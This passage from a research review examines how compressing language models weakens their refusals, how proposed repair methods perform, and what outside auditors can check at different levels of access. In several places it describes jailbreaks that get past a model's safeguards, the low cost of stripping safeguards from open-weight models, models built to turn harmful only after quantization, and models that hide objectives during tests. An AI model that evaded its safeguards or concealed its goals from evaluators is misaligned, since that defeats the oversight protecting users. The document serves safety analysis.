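With weights and activations quantized to 4 bits (W4A4), Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench using the method, compared with 57.5% using OSTQuant, the best competing method, and 62.6% at full precision. The method therefore recovered about half of the loss that remained under OSTQuant. Its gains over OSTQuant were only 0.8 points for Llama 2 7B and 0.3 for Qwen2 7B. The researchers compared values of α on the same benchmark, and raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the Llama 3.1 score by 2.0 points, so part of the method's 2.6-point advantage on that model may come from picking a favourable α.

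SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so it is a weak guide to refusals. Alignment training does not always raise scores on it. On questions about offensive content, the pre-trained Llama 3.1 scored 69.4%, while the aligned version scored 56.8%. Wee and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Qwen2 7B and report that the model resisted them best with their method, but a test on one model is little evidence that the method preserves refusals in general.

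The method took only about 26 minutes to optimise Llama 2 7B on one GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the resulting model keeps the full memory saving. But the method requires the pre-trained version of the model, which not every developer publishes.

### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Another approach is to leave the weights that matter most for safety unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues give each weight the score

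score = I_safe − β · I_gen.

For each weight, I_safe is the average squared gradient of a loss on harmful requests, which estimates how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the model's behaviour on them. I_gen is the same quantity for ordinary instructions. Subtracting it lowers the score of weights that matter for both. The researchers add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

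In their main tests they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, which gives up most of the saving:

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight.

At 11.2 bits per weight, this method reduces the memory for weights by 30%, compared with 75% for a uniform 4-bit copy, not counting the space needed to record which weights are stored at 16 bits. Keeping 40% of the weights at 16 bits would take 8.8 bits per weight, and keeping 20% would take 6.4. A plain 8-bit copy would be smaller than the 11.2-bit and 8.8-bit versions. Two 8-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), had little effect on safe replies in the same study, so they are a simpler option for an operator who has enough memory for 11.2 bits per weight.

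The protected models often did better than the full-precision originals. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Model and language | Full precision | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |

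Leaving weights unchanged can't by itself make a model safer than the original, so Llama's jump from 15% to 66% in Korean must have another cause, probably some effect of rounding the other 40%. The model might have started refusing nearly everything in Korean, or it might have stopped producing the irrelevant replies that the judge didn't count as safe. A test with harmless Korean requests would help distinguish these explanations. In English, the protected Llama won more comparisons on AlpacaEval than the original did, so it evidently still answered ordinary instructions.

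The English results also give little support to the idea that these particular weights are critical. When the researchers reduced the protected share of Llama's weights from 60% to 20%, harmful answers on one test fell slightly, from 7.3% to 6.7%, although less protection should have made the model less safe. Their score worked better on that test than SNIP, the older criterion that *Q-resafe* uses, but SNIP led to fewer harmful answers on another set of harmful requests at all three levels of protection. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their score is better. There was no damage to repair on either test, because plain AWQ hadn't increased harmful answers.

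### Pruning that depends on the prompt

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, protect channels from pruning only when a prompt looks harmful. Their method builds on probe pruning, which first runs a small part of the input through a few layers and uses the result to decide which channels to skip. The researchers record in advance how active each channel is on harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity on a new prompt is closer to the harmful pattern by a set margin, the method reserves space for the channels most active on harmful prompts.

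For a layer with 100 channels and a pruning level of 30%, the model keeps 70. If a prompt looks harmful, the model keeps the 30 channels most active on harmful prompts, plus 40 others selected by the usual importance score. For any other prompt, all 70 are selected by the usual score.

At this level of pruning, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of prompts, compared with 38% under ordinary probe pruning and 32% when the channels were chosen at random. The relative gain over probe pruning was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, at 13%. Patel and colleagues also measured how often a pruned model matched the unpruned one in refusing or answering a prompt. For Llama, agreement rose from 62.4% to 74.1%, while the rate of wrongly answered prompts fell from 31.3% to 25.4%. That fall can account for at most 5.9 of the 11.7 percentage points of extra agreement, so the rest must come from fewer mistaken refusals. The figures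 in the paper's text differ from those in its table but lead to the same conclusion.

This is the best evidence for any of these methods that the model didn't give fewer harmful answers just because it refused more often. But the comparison is with another pruned model, and the protected Llama still disagreed with the unpruned one on about a quarter of prompts.

The method saves computation but probably little or no memory, because different prompts need different channels and the operator has to keep the whole model available. Its protection depends on recognising harmful prompts, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss some. A harmful request written to produce activity similar to that of a harmless one would get no protection.

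### Patching a quantized model

*Q-resafe* repairs a model's safety after quantization. It gives the original and quantized models the same prompts and labels the original's replies as preferred. It then trains the quantized model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred replies more likely relative to the others. The training changes only the weights with the highest SNIP scores. A weight's SNIP score is the absolute value of the weight multiplied by its loss gradient.

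The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered. The original model answered 0.3%.

| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |
| With safety patch | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 12.4 |

The patch removed most of the damage at 4 bits, even though its training prompts were harmless conversations. Making the quantized model's replies more like the original's in general apparently also restored its refusals. The patched Llama did worse when the data used in quantization contained harmful examples, answering about 14% of harmful requests, though that was far fewer than without the patch.

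Selecting which weights to patch mainly saves computing time. Patching 60% of them took 1.2 GPU-hours, and the model then answered 1.8% of harmful requests. Patching all of them took 2.1 GPU-hours and reduced this to 1.6%, with a slightly higher conversation-quality score. With no weights selected, and therefore no patch, the model answered 42.2%. This shows that patching helps, but it does not prove the paper's claim that the selection is essential.

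The researchers designed the patch to use the same low-precision format as the model, so it should preserve the memory saving, but they report no file sizes. For AWQ they used a different version, which keeps critical weights at 16 bits without further training. If it protected 60% of weights, their default share, it would need an average of 11.2 bits per weight. In one test that sampled answers more randomly, the share of harmful answers rose from 29.8% to 37.1% after AWQ, but to 30.6% when the critical weights were protected.

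Scores on conversation-quality benchmarks changed little after patching. These benchmarks would detect a model that refused most ordinary instructions, but not one that had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound alarming.

### Restoring the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili repair pruned models by editing a single layer. They take the refusal direction r from the original model and change the two weight matrices that write the layer's output:

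W_new = W + α r rᵀ W.

The added term enlarges the part of the output that lies along r by a fraction equal to α times the squared length of r. With α at 0.02, that part grows by 2% if r has length 1 and by 50% if r has length 5. The formula uses r at its original length, so the same α may have very different effects in different models.

The edit amplifies what the layer already produces along this direction. If the layer's output on a harmless request points away from refusal, the edit strengthens that too. The method therefore won't necessarily increase refusals of harmless requests, but the researchers didn't test this on the repaired models.

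They report relative changes in how often attacks succeed. Applied to their earlier results for Llama 2 7B, these give the following numbers of answered requests out of 100:

| Version | Plain request, before repair | After | Adversarial suffix, before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 16 | – | 9 | – |
| Wanda, refusals | 17 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Wanda, ordinary text | 17 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
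| Magnitude | 60 | 48 | 35 | 30 |

The repair undid about two-thirds of the extra vulnerability to suffixes in the copy pruned with ordinary text. It helped the magnitude-pruned copy much less, and that copy became slightly easier to attack through altered sampling without the chat format (from 49.6% to about 51%). The Llama 3 figures are harder to trust. For one copy, the paper reports an 18.4% fall in answers to plain requests, but that copy had answered only one request in 100 before the repair.

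Scores on ordinary benchmarks moved by at most 2 points. The edit fills in the zeros that pruning created in the two matrices, but those matrices hold only about 1% of the weights in Llama 2 7B, so overall sparsity falls from 50% to about 49.5%. Chhabra and Khalili didn't try the edit on quantized models, where the refusal direction usually stays in place even when refusals are lost.

### Testing the repaired version

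The methods differ in what their tests covered and in how much memory they save:

| Method | Data on harmful requests | Data on harmless requests | Memory saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-dip penalty | None | None | All |
| Zeroth-order steps | Yes | None | All |
| Contrastive quantization | One model | None | All |
| Critical-weight protection | Yes, in three languages | Ordinary English instructions | 30% saved instead of 75% |
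| Prompt-dependent pruning | Yes | Agreement with unpruned model | Little or none, but less computation |
| *Q-resafe* patch | Yes | Ordinary instructions | Probably all |
| Restored refusal direction | Yes | None | Nearly all |

For 4-bit models, the *Q-resafe* patch has the strongest results on harmful requests, though it was tested on older models. Extra safety training before quantization is simpler and has good results on Llama 3. Neither method has been adequately tested on harmless requests.

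A method's good average result doesn't show that a particular repaired file is safe. With the same patch, 1.8% of harmful requests were answered at 4 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. With protected weights, Gemma gave safe replies to 92% of harmful requests in English but 54% in Korean. Sampling settings can matter more than compression. The unquantized Llama 2 answered 0.3% of harmful requests, but 29.8% in a separate test at a high temperature.

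Later changes can also make a repair fail. If a developer trains a model to be more robust and someone else quantizes it, the model's safety still depends on the format and calibration text that person chooses. Converting a patched model to another format rounds its weights again and may undo the patch. An operator may also compress the cache, which needs a separate repair.

None of these studies reports a conditional flip rate for its repaired models, so a copy that matches the original's refusal rate may still answer some requests that the original refused. To find out, a tester has to run the exact file that will be released, with the software, cache precision and sampling settings that users will have, and compare its reply to each request with the original's. The requests should include harmless ones that sound harmful, and cover every language the model is meant to support.

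## How far the need for white-box access limits misuse

Deng's ethics note gives one reason for thinking that the audit can do little harm, which is that it requires white-box access. That reason supports the conclusion only with the help of two premises that Deng leaves unstated. Written out in full, the argument is:

- The audit needs a model's internal activations.
- Most people who might misuse its findings can't get those activations.
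- People who can get them gain little from the audit.
- The audit therefore adds little to the harm that people can do with a compressed model.

The rarity of white-box access isn't enough to show that misuse is limited, because one person with that access could do a lot of damage. The argument also needs the premise that an attacker would gain little from the access. If the gain is small enough, it hardly matters how many people have access.

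The audit needs activations because it scores two candidate answers at every layer, so customers can't run it on a service that returns only text. But one person with access can run it and share the results. Deng has already published which of the tested models rely most on their late layers, and anyone can read that result without access to the weights. A list of the requests that a popular compressed model is likely to answer would be just as easy to share.

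Anyone with black-box access to a compressed copy can also look for the weakness without the audit, by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. In Kadadekar's tests, this was a better guide than probing the models' internals. The need for white-box access limits who can run the audit, but it doesn't stop others from learning that a model is fragile.

### Finding, causing and benefiting

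Misuse of a fragile model involves the ability to find where its refusals will fail, the ability to make them fail by compressing the model, and the ability to send a harmful request and use the answer. These three abilities may belong to three different people.

Finding the weakness, causing it and benefiting from it require different kinds of access. Finding it with Deng's audit requires reading activations. Causing it requires control of the weights or the software that runs them, but an operator can do it without inspecting the model's internals, for example by changing the precision of the cache. Anyone who can chat with the model can benefit from the weakness.

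| Person | Finding the weakness | Causing it | Benefiting from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a closed model | Can't run the audit, but can send test requests | No | Only if the provider's own changes have weakened refusals |
| User of a hosted, compressed open-weight model | Can send test requests, or download the original weights and audit those | No, but can choose among hosts | Yes, without any access to the weights |
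| Person who downloads the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, out of the developer's sight |
| Insider or thief with closed weights | Yes | Yes, on a private copy; some insiders could also alter the live service | Yes |

Only the first of the three abilities requires white-box access. If a host has compressed a model and weakened its refusals, the host's customers can get harmful answers without understanding the model's internals or knowing that it is compressed.

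Someone who misuses a model through a hosting company is easier to catch than someone who runs it at home. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a company that specialises in hosting models knows which ones it is running, so a developer could arrange with it to monitor how the developer's models are used. By default, though, the developer sees none of the requests.

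Deng's audit would currently help a hosted user very little, because it doesn't predict failures under quantization, and the known differences between hosts are mostly in precision. A user who audited the downloaded weights would also have to guess how the host had changed them. Sending the host a few dozen requests would be quicker and more reliable.

### Models with closed weights

For closed models, the need for white-box access limits misuse largely as Deng's argument requires. A customer can't read the activations, choose the compression or keep a copy of the model. The provider can monitor for misuse and, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, can in theory restrict or block access if it finds any. It can also repair a fragile model without persuading anyone to replace an old file.

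One of Deng's less prominent results strengthens this case. It suggests that someone who can't compress the model would learn little from a leaked list of high-dip items about how to attack the uncompressed model through its prompts. Deng compared the size of each item's dip with how often the model's answer changed when the text in front of the question changed. In the smallest Qwen model, the correlation was about 0.08, close to zero. Across 12 models, those with larger dips were if anything less easily swayed, with a correlation of −0.58, though with so few models that is barely distinguishable from chance. This evidence is indirect, because the items weren't harmful requests and the changes weren't jailbreaks.

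Closed weights don't protect refusals completely. Some providers let customers train a closed model further on their own data, and Kapoor and colleagues cite research showing that this can undo alignment too. A provider may also compress its own model to save money, and customers can then exploit any weakness that results. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself, and recommend examining how well the provider's safeguards work.

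The exclusion also applies only to one set of weights, and an open model with similar abilities may follow within months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared open-weight and closed models using an index of cybersecurity ability from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap stays the same, someone who can't audit or compress today's leading model could probably do both to an open model of similar cyber ability by the middle of next year.

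### Models that anyone can download

The main objection to Deng's sentence is that the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models Deng audited are all open-weight. For these models, the need for white-box access excludes almost nobody.

Deng is also making the audit easy to run. The planned release includes a version that re-analyses saved results without a graphics card, one for a single 24 GB card, and a full one that needs 96 GB. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a 24 GB card, which many people own for playing games, can hold the 7- and 8-billion-weight models that supply most of the paper's evidence.

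Hardware is still an obstacle with the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, the memory of nearly sixty of those cards. Kapoor and colleagues note that cost and expertise can remain practical barriers after a developer publishes the weights. But people can rent computers by the hour, so these barriers mainly exclude casual users.

The models that Deng tested are also fairly weak by current standards, and someone intent on misuse would gain little from a Mistral 7B that had stopped refusing. GLM-5.3 is a more serious case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests comparing the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and released it only to selected organisations because it could build cyberattacks.

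*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives results from two tests. In the first, which required building a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In the second, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview at 6. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

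Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But US government testers reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's abilities, judging it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This evidence makes lost refusals in open models more worrying, because the models can now give more dangerous help. It also makes Deng's audit less useful to an attacker, who can usually get that help from GLM-5.3 without compressing anything.

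GLM-5.3 also shows how suddenly the access condition can stop applying. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced the model in August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls and gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions. The public couldn't have run the audit on GLM-5.3 until the weights were published, at which point anyone with enough hardware could.

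That change is permanent, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If someone later discovers that a compression method removes the refusals from a popular open model, the developer can publish a better version, but the fragile version will remain in circulation.

The institute also lists benefits of open weights, including safety research that would be impossible without them. Deng's study is an example. Open access undermines the study's ethics note, but it also allowed an independent researcher to do the work and allows others to check it.

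### What the audit adds to existing risk

For open models, then, Deng's conclusion has to rest on the premise that people with access gain little. Kapoor and colleagues provide a way of testing it. They focus on marginal risk, meaning the harm that something adds beyond what people could already do. Their assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
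2. Establish how large the risk is already.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of added risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They devised these steps for open models, used them to examine seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The steps also suit Deng's audit if the baseline is a world with the same open models but without the audit. Deng's ethics note is very incomplete by this standard. Deng considers who could run the audit, which is part of identifying the threat, but doesn't specify a harm or compare the audit with other methods.

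The most plausible threat is someone with a suitable computer who wants harmful instructions and uses the audit to find a compressed model that will provide them.

Anyone who holds a model's weights already poses a high risk, because they have more direct ways to weaken its refusals. When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, the model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI added that safeguards on any open-weight model "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however robust they are. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Vonk gives a figure of about $1,200.

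Existing defences do little to stop someone who runs a model privately. The developer can't see the requests, and a licence that forbids misuse is easy to ignore. The remaining defences are mostly outside the model, such as email filters that catch scams and software updates that fix security flaws. They work equally well whether or not an attacker used the audit.

There is no direct evidence that the audit would add to the risk, and a rough calculation suggests that it would save an attacker little effort. In the earlier example, late-layer compression made 16 of 278 answers fail, and 14 of those were in the half with the larger dips. An attacker who tested only that half would find those 14 with 139 tests instead of 278. At one second per test, this would save a little over two minutes, and running the audit would take up part of that time.

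Preparing the audit would take much longer. Requests for dangerous help don't come as matched pairs with one-word answers, so an attacker would have to construct suitable pairs, and nobody has yet shown that such pairs predict what the model would do with the real request. The audit is also not a reliable way to choose between models.

The audit also takes more memory than a direct trial because it has to run on the intact model, which is about four times the size of a 4-bit copy. An attacker can instead download a ready-made compressed copy and try some requests. The audit is more useful to a developer, who already has the intact model, may not have compressed versions to test yet, and benefits more from a warning before release than after.

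This difference also makes the added risk easier to defend against, because a developer who gets the warning can still fix the model or tell users which formats to avoid. Deng's test items are harmless, so publishing them doesn't give anyone a working attack.

On present evidence, the claim that people with access gain little is therefore probably right. Deng's conclusion also holds for open models, but for a different reason from the one in the ethics note. The audit of an open model does little harm because an attacker could learn almost all of the same things from a few trial requests, even if every attacker had the weights.

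### When the audit could matter more

The estimate of low marginal risk assumes, most importantly, that refusals will remain easy to remove in other ways. That could change, because several research groups are trying to train open models whose refusals survive tampering. If they succeeded against the direct methods but overlooked compression, a tool for finding weaknesses under compression would become much more valuable to an attacker. It would also become more valuable to developers, who could use it to find those weaknesses first.

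The estimate would also change if a better audit accurately predicted lost refusals in ordinary conversation, for common formats and without special test items. Someone could then search a very large model for weak points before paying to compress it. Anyone publishing such an audit could not rely on Deng's sentence and would have to repeat the comparison with existing methods.

Some misusers may care more about concealment than convenience. A compressed copy looks routine, so it attracts less suspicion than a model openly altered to remove its refusals. Someone who wanted to distribute a deliberately weakened copy, or to sabotage a service from the inside, might use the audit to learn in advance which ordinary-looking change would do the most damage. They could learn the same thing by trying each change, so the audit would again add little unless trials were expensive.

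Assessments of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws automatically. They judged it low and knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded. One of their stated assumptions was that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved.

That assumption looked less secure by autumn 2026. The House committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source AI tool for testing computer security, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

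By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert sees this as a weakness in the case for banning open models, as Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. However, a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Fasano and colleagues also accept that the model's abilities can help people defend computer systems, and any full assessment would have to weigh this benefit against the attacks.

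None of these reports links an attack to compression, but they show that open models are becoming more capable. As they improve, the same small advantage to an attacker could do more harm.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for harms that nobody has thought of. The main benefit of Deng's audit would be to warn developers before they compress a model, but neither that benefit nor the risk of misuse has been proven for refusals.

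### Leaked and stolen weights

The need for white-box access protects a closed model only while its weights stay private. A thief, or an insider who copies the weights, can do everything that a person who downloads an open model can do. But the audit would help a thief even less than a downloader. Someone with a leading company's weights can already run the whole model on private machines, where no provider can monitor requests or cut off access. Learning which refusals would fail under compression would add little to that.

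Reports of theft in AI often concern a model's outputs rather than its weights. The House committee writes that China is using "stolen intelligence" to catch up, but the investigations it cites found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models. A developer can train a new model on those outputs, as in distillation, without obtaining the original's weights. Deng found that the size of the wrong-dip depends on how a developer trained the model, so an audit of the new model would be an unreliable guide to the original.

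A clearer example of a developer losing control of its weights came in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA 1 with restrictions on who could have it. Kapoor and colleagues use the release to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce, because users can share the files directly with one another even if the developer objects. Meta had chosen to give the weights to outsiders, so the case is weak evidence about how well a company can guard weights that never leave its own servers. It is better evidence about cases where a developer supplies a model to customers, hosts or outside evaluators under an agreement.

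Compression slightly increases the risk that a model's weights are stolen or leaked. Each compressed version is another file to protect, and it is smaller and runs on cheaper machines than the original. If a company supplies a compressed copy for customers to run on their own equipment, the model is still legally closed but much less closed in practice, because keeping it from most misusers depends on how well every customer protects the file.

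### Harm without an attacker

The access argument concerns deliberate misuse, but fragile refusals can also cause unintended harm. If an engineer deploys a compressed model after checking only its quality, a user in distress may ask it for something dangerous and get an answer that the original model would have withheld. This can happen without either of them trying to defeat a safeguard or looking at the model's activations.

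The number of people exposed to this risk is growing. The House committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that uses at the three companies the committee examined, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), include customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The committee is concerned about dependence on China and argues for American alternatives, but the same advantages would lead companies to use open models from any country.

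Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US provider's servers, and that one of its assistants handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one, so the developer had no customer relationship through which to send a safety warning.

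Suppose an assistant of this size ran on a compressed model, 1 in 10,000 messages was a harmful request, and compression had reversed 5% of the refusals. The assistant would receive eight harmful requests a day and answer about 150 a year that the original would have refused. These rates are invented, and other filters might catch some of the answers. The example shows only that a loss too small to notice in a short test can affect many conversations when the model is in constant use.

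People who download models can also be victims of misuse, because an attacker can prepare a model that behaves safely at full precision and turns harmful only after quantization. Deng's audit offers little protection against this, because it isn't suited to quantization.

Limiting access to the audit would not prevent accidents, and wider use of it might prevent some. The practical difficulty for most companies is finding out which models they are running. The House committee points out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, whose buyers may never learn where it came from. According to Smalley, the report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. Such a list would help a buyer spot models whose refusals had not been tested only if it recorded how each model had been compressed as well as who had made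 it.

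## What outside auditors can check with less access

Deng's audit needs access to a model's internals, which independent evaluators and misusers both have if the model is open-weight. If the model is closed, neither can run the audit from a customer's account, and evaluators can't check what the developer reports about it. This matters less for refusals lost in compression, because evaluators can learn a good deal about them from outputs alone, as long as they can query the model both before and after compression.

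### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only outputs will miss serious faults. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones to try. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, so a compressed model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may seem unchanged if a filter blocks its answers. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

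With white-box access, auditors can calculate how each change to a request would affect the reply, and use this to search for failures. These searches often produce strings of apparent nonsense that no person would think of trying. This matters for compression because adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a request, revealed damage in Chhabra and Khalili's Wanda-pruned models that plain requests mostly did not. Auditors with black-box access can't tailor a suffix to the model they are testing, but they can borrow suffixes that researchers found on open models. Casper and colleagues count these among the most effective attacks on closed models.

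Grey-box access lies between these two levels and reveals part of a model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Auditors could use the documents to find out which version of the model customers are using and at what cache precision, which they can't learn from the weights alone.

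Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's outputs can't prove that it has no hidden objectives, because a model that hid a dangerous objective during tests would produce the same results as a model that had none. They accept that such tests are enough to show that a model has a certain ability or to estimate limits on how biased it is.

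One paper ranks access in five levels: behavioural, outside-the-box, grey-box, white-box and "state-embedded". For each of 21 laws and other frameworks, it compares the level of access that the required evidence assumes with the level that independent evaluators usually get. It calls any shortfall the audit gap, and finds one in all seven of its main examples for at least some safety claims. The ratings are matters of judgement, and the paper checks only four of the 21 frameworks against the primary legal text.

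A behavioural test can measure how often a compressed model refuses the requests on a given list, because this only requires seeing the model's outputs. No list can prove that compression has left every other refusal intact. But there is no particular reason to expect that rounding a model's weights would make the model hide the damage during a test, so untested requests are a bigger worry here than concealment.

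Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which developers would add internal evidence to their refusal counts. To support a claim that a model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons, for example, a developer would supply:

- a simple classifier that recognises such requests from the model's activations;
- an experiment in which disabling certain components makes the model refuse less often;
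- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would reproduce the results in a secure enclave, which is hardware that runs code on sealed data without exposing it. The verifier might get one day on one high-end processor, and would publish the outcome whether or not it matched the original results.

Azizi and colleagues found that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so a compressed model could pass the classifier test after losing its refusals. The verifier would need to run the other two tests, and count refusals, on the compressed version itself.

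### Access compared with more questions

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, meaning access to a system's outputs. This shows how the system behaves in practice, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Cen and Alur leave open which audits need deeper access.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor in each of three tasks. They varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size.

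In the first task, the probe estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. With larger probes, using more queries (up to 100) reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The second task was to detect a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance. Their scores improved as they had access to more of the internals, including the layer closest to the input.

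The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The score is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, and those trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. Access to more layers added little. On kinds of lie that weren't in the training data, even probes with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67, so deeper access can give an auditor false confidence.

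None of these tasks involved refusals or compression, but measuring a loss of refusals is most like the first. Goyal and colleagues explain that a difference between two averages of a model's outputs depends on information the outputs already contain. A fall in refusal rate is such a difference, so an auditor would probably gain more from sending extra requests than from seeing the model's activations. Explaining the fall, or predicting it before compression, may still require access to the model's internals.

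### Security, confidentiality and cost

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that weights or trade secrets could leak. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the techniques they propose for testing a model's refusals could also help someone find and disable the components that produce those refusals.

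Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use a model's internals without being able to copy the model. A developer could run an auditor's code on the model and return the results, which they call "de facto white-box" access. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules, like those for financial auditors, could add penalties for leaks. With such measures, they think the risk could be similar to that from a developer's own employees.

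They admit that a remote system of this kind is hard to design, because some results, such as the product of a layer's weights and its inputs, might allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. This concern applies to Deng's audit, because the logit lens multiplies activations by the model's output matrix. A developer could run the audit and return only the wrong-dip for each item, which would reveal far less than the full list of token scores at every layer.

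Black-box access also carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary interfaces to extract training data, imitate leading models and find jailbreaks. Refusing auditors access to the internals therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Deep access can also be expensive. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. That money covers far more than compression. Comparing refusals in two versions of a model might take only about a thousand replies, so cost is not a good reason to skip it.

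### What each compression test needs

The tests for compression damage require very different levels of access:

| Test | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | Replies from both versions | Failures on requests outside the list |
| Refusal-wording screen | Replies from both versions | Lost refusals that leave the wording of the others unchanged |
| Final margin | The original model's probabilities for two candidate tokens | Replies that go wrong later in the text |
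| Cache diagnostic | Control of the cache's precision, layer by layer | Damage from compressed weights |
| Refusal-direction comparison | Activations from both versions | Lost refusals that leave the direction in place |
| Wrong-dip | Activations from every layer of the original | Most failures caused by quantization |

A refusal test is the most direct check. Even if a compressed model still refuses all 450 test requests that the original model refused, it could comply with up to about 0.7% of similar requests (3/450, the usual 95% upper limit when a test finds no failures). The rate could be higher for requests in another language or with an adversarial suffix.

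The cache diagnostic doesn't require reading activations. A customer can't run it on a live service, but an operator could run it at an auditor's request. For an open-weight model, auditors could run the same software themselves, though they would still have to ask the operator which cache settings customers get.

The final margin, Deng's better guide to quantization failures, needs less access than the wrong-dip. A model turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels when an auditor compares two tokens at a temperature of 1:

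log p(a) − log p(b) = logit(a) − logit(b).

An auditor can calculate the margin without the weights if the service returns the two probabilities being compared. If these are 60% and 30%, the margin is log(60/30), or about 0.69. Deng tested this measure on one-word answers, so its usefulness for refusals is still uncertain.

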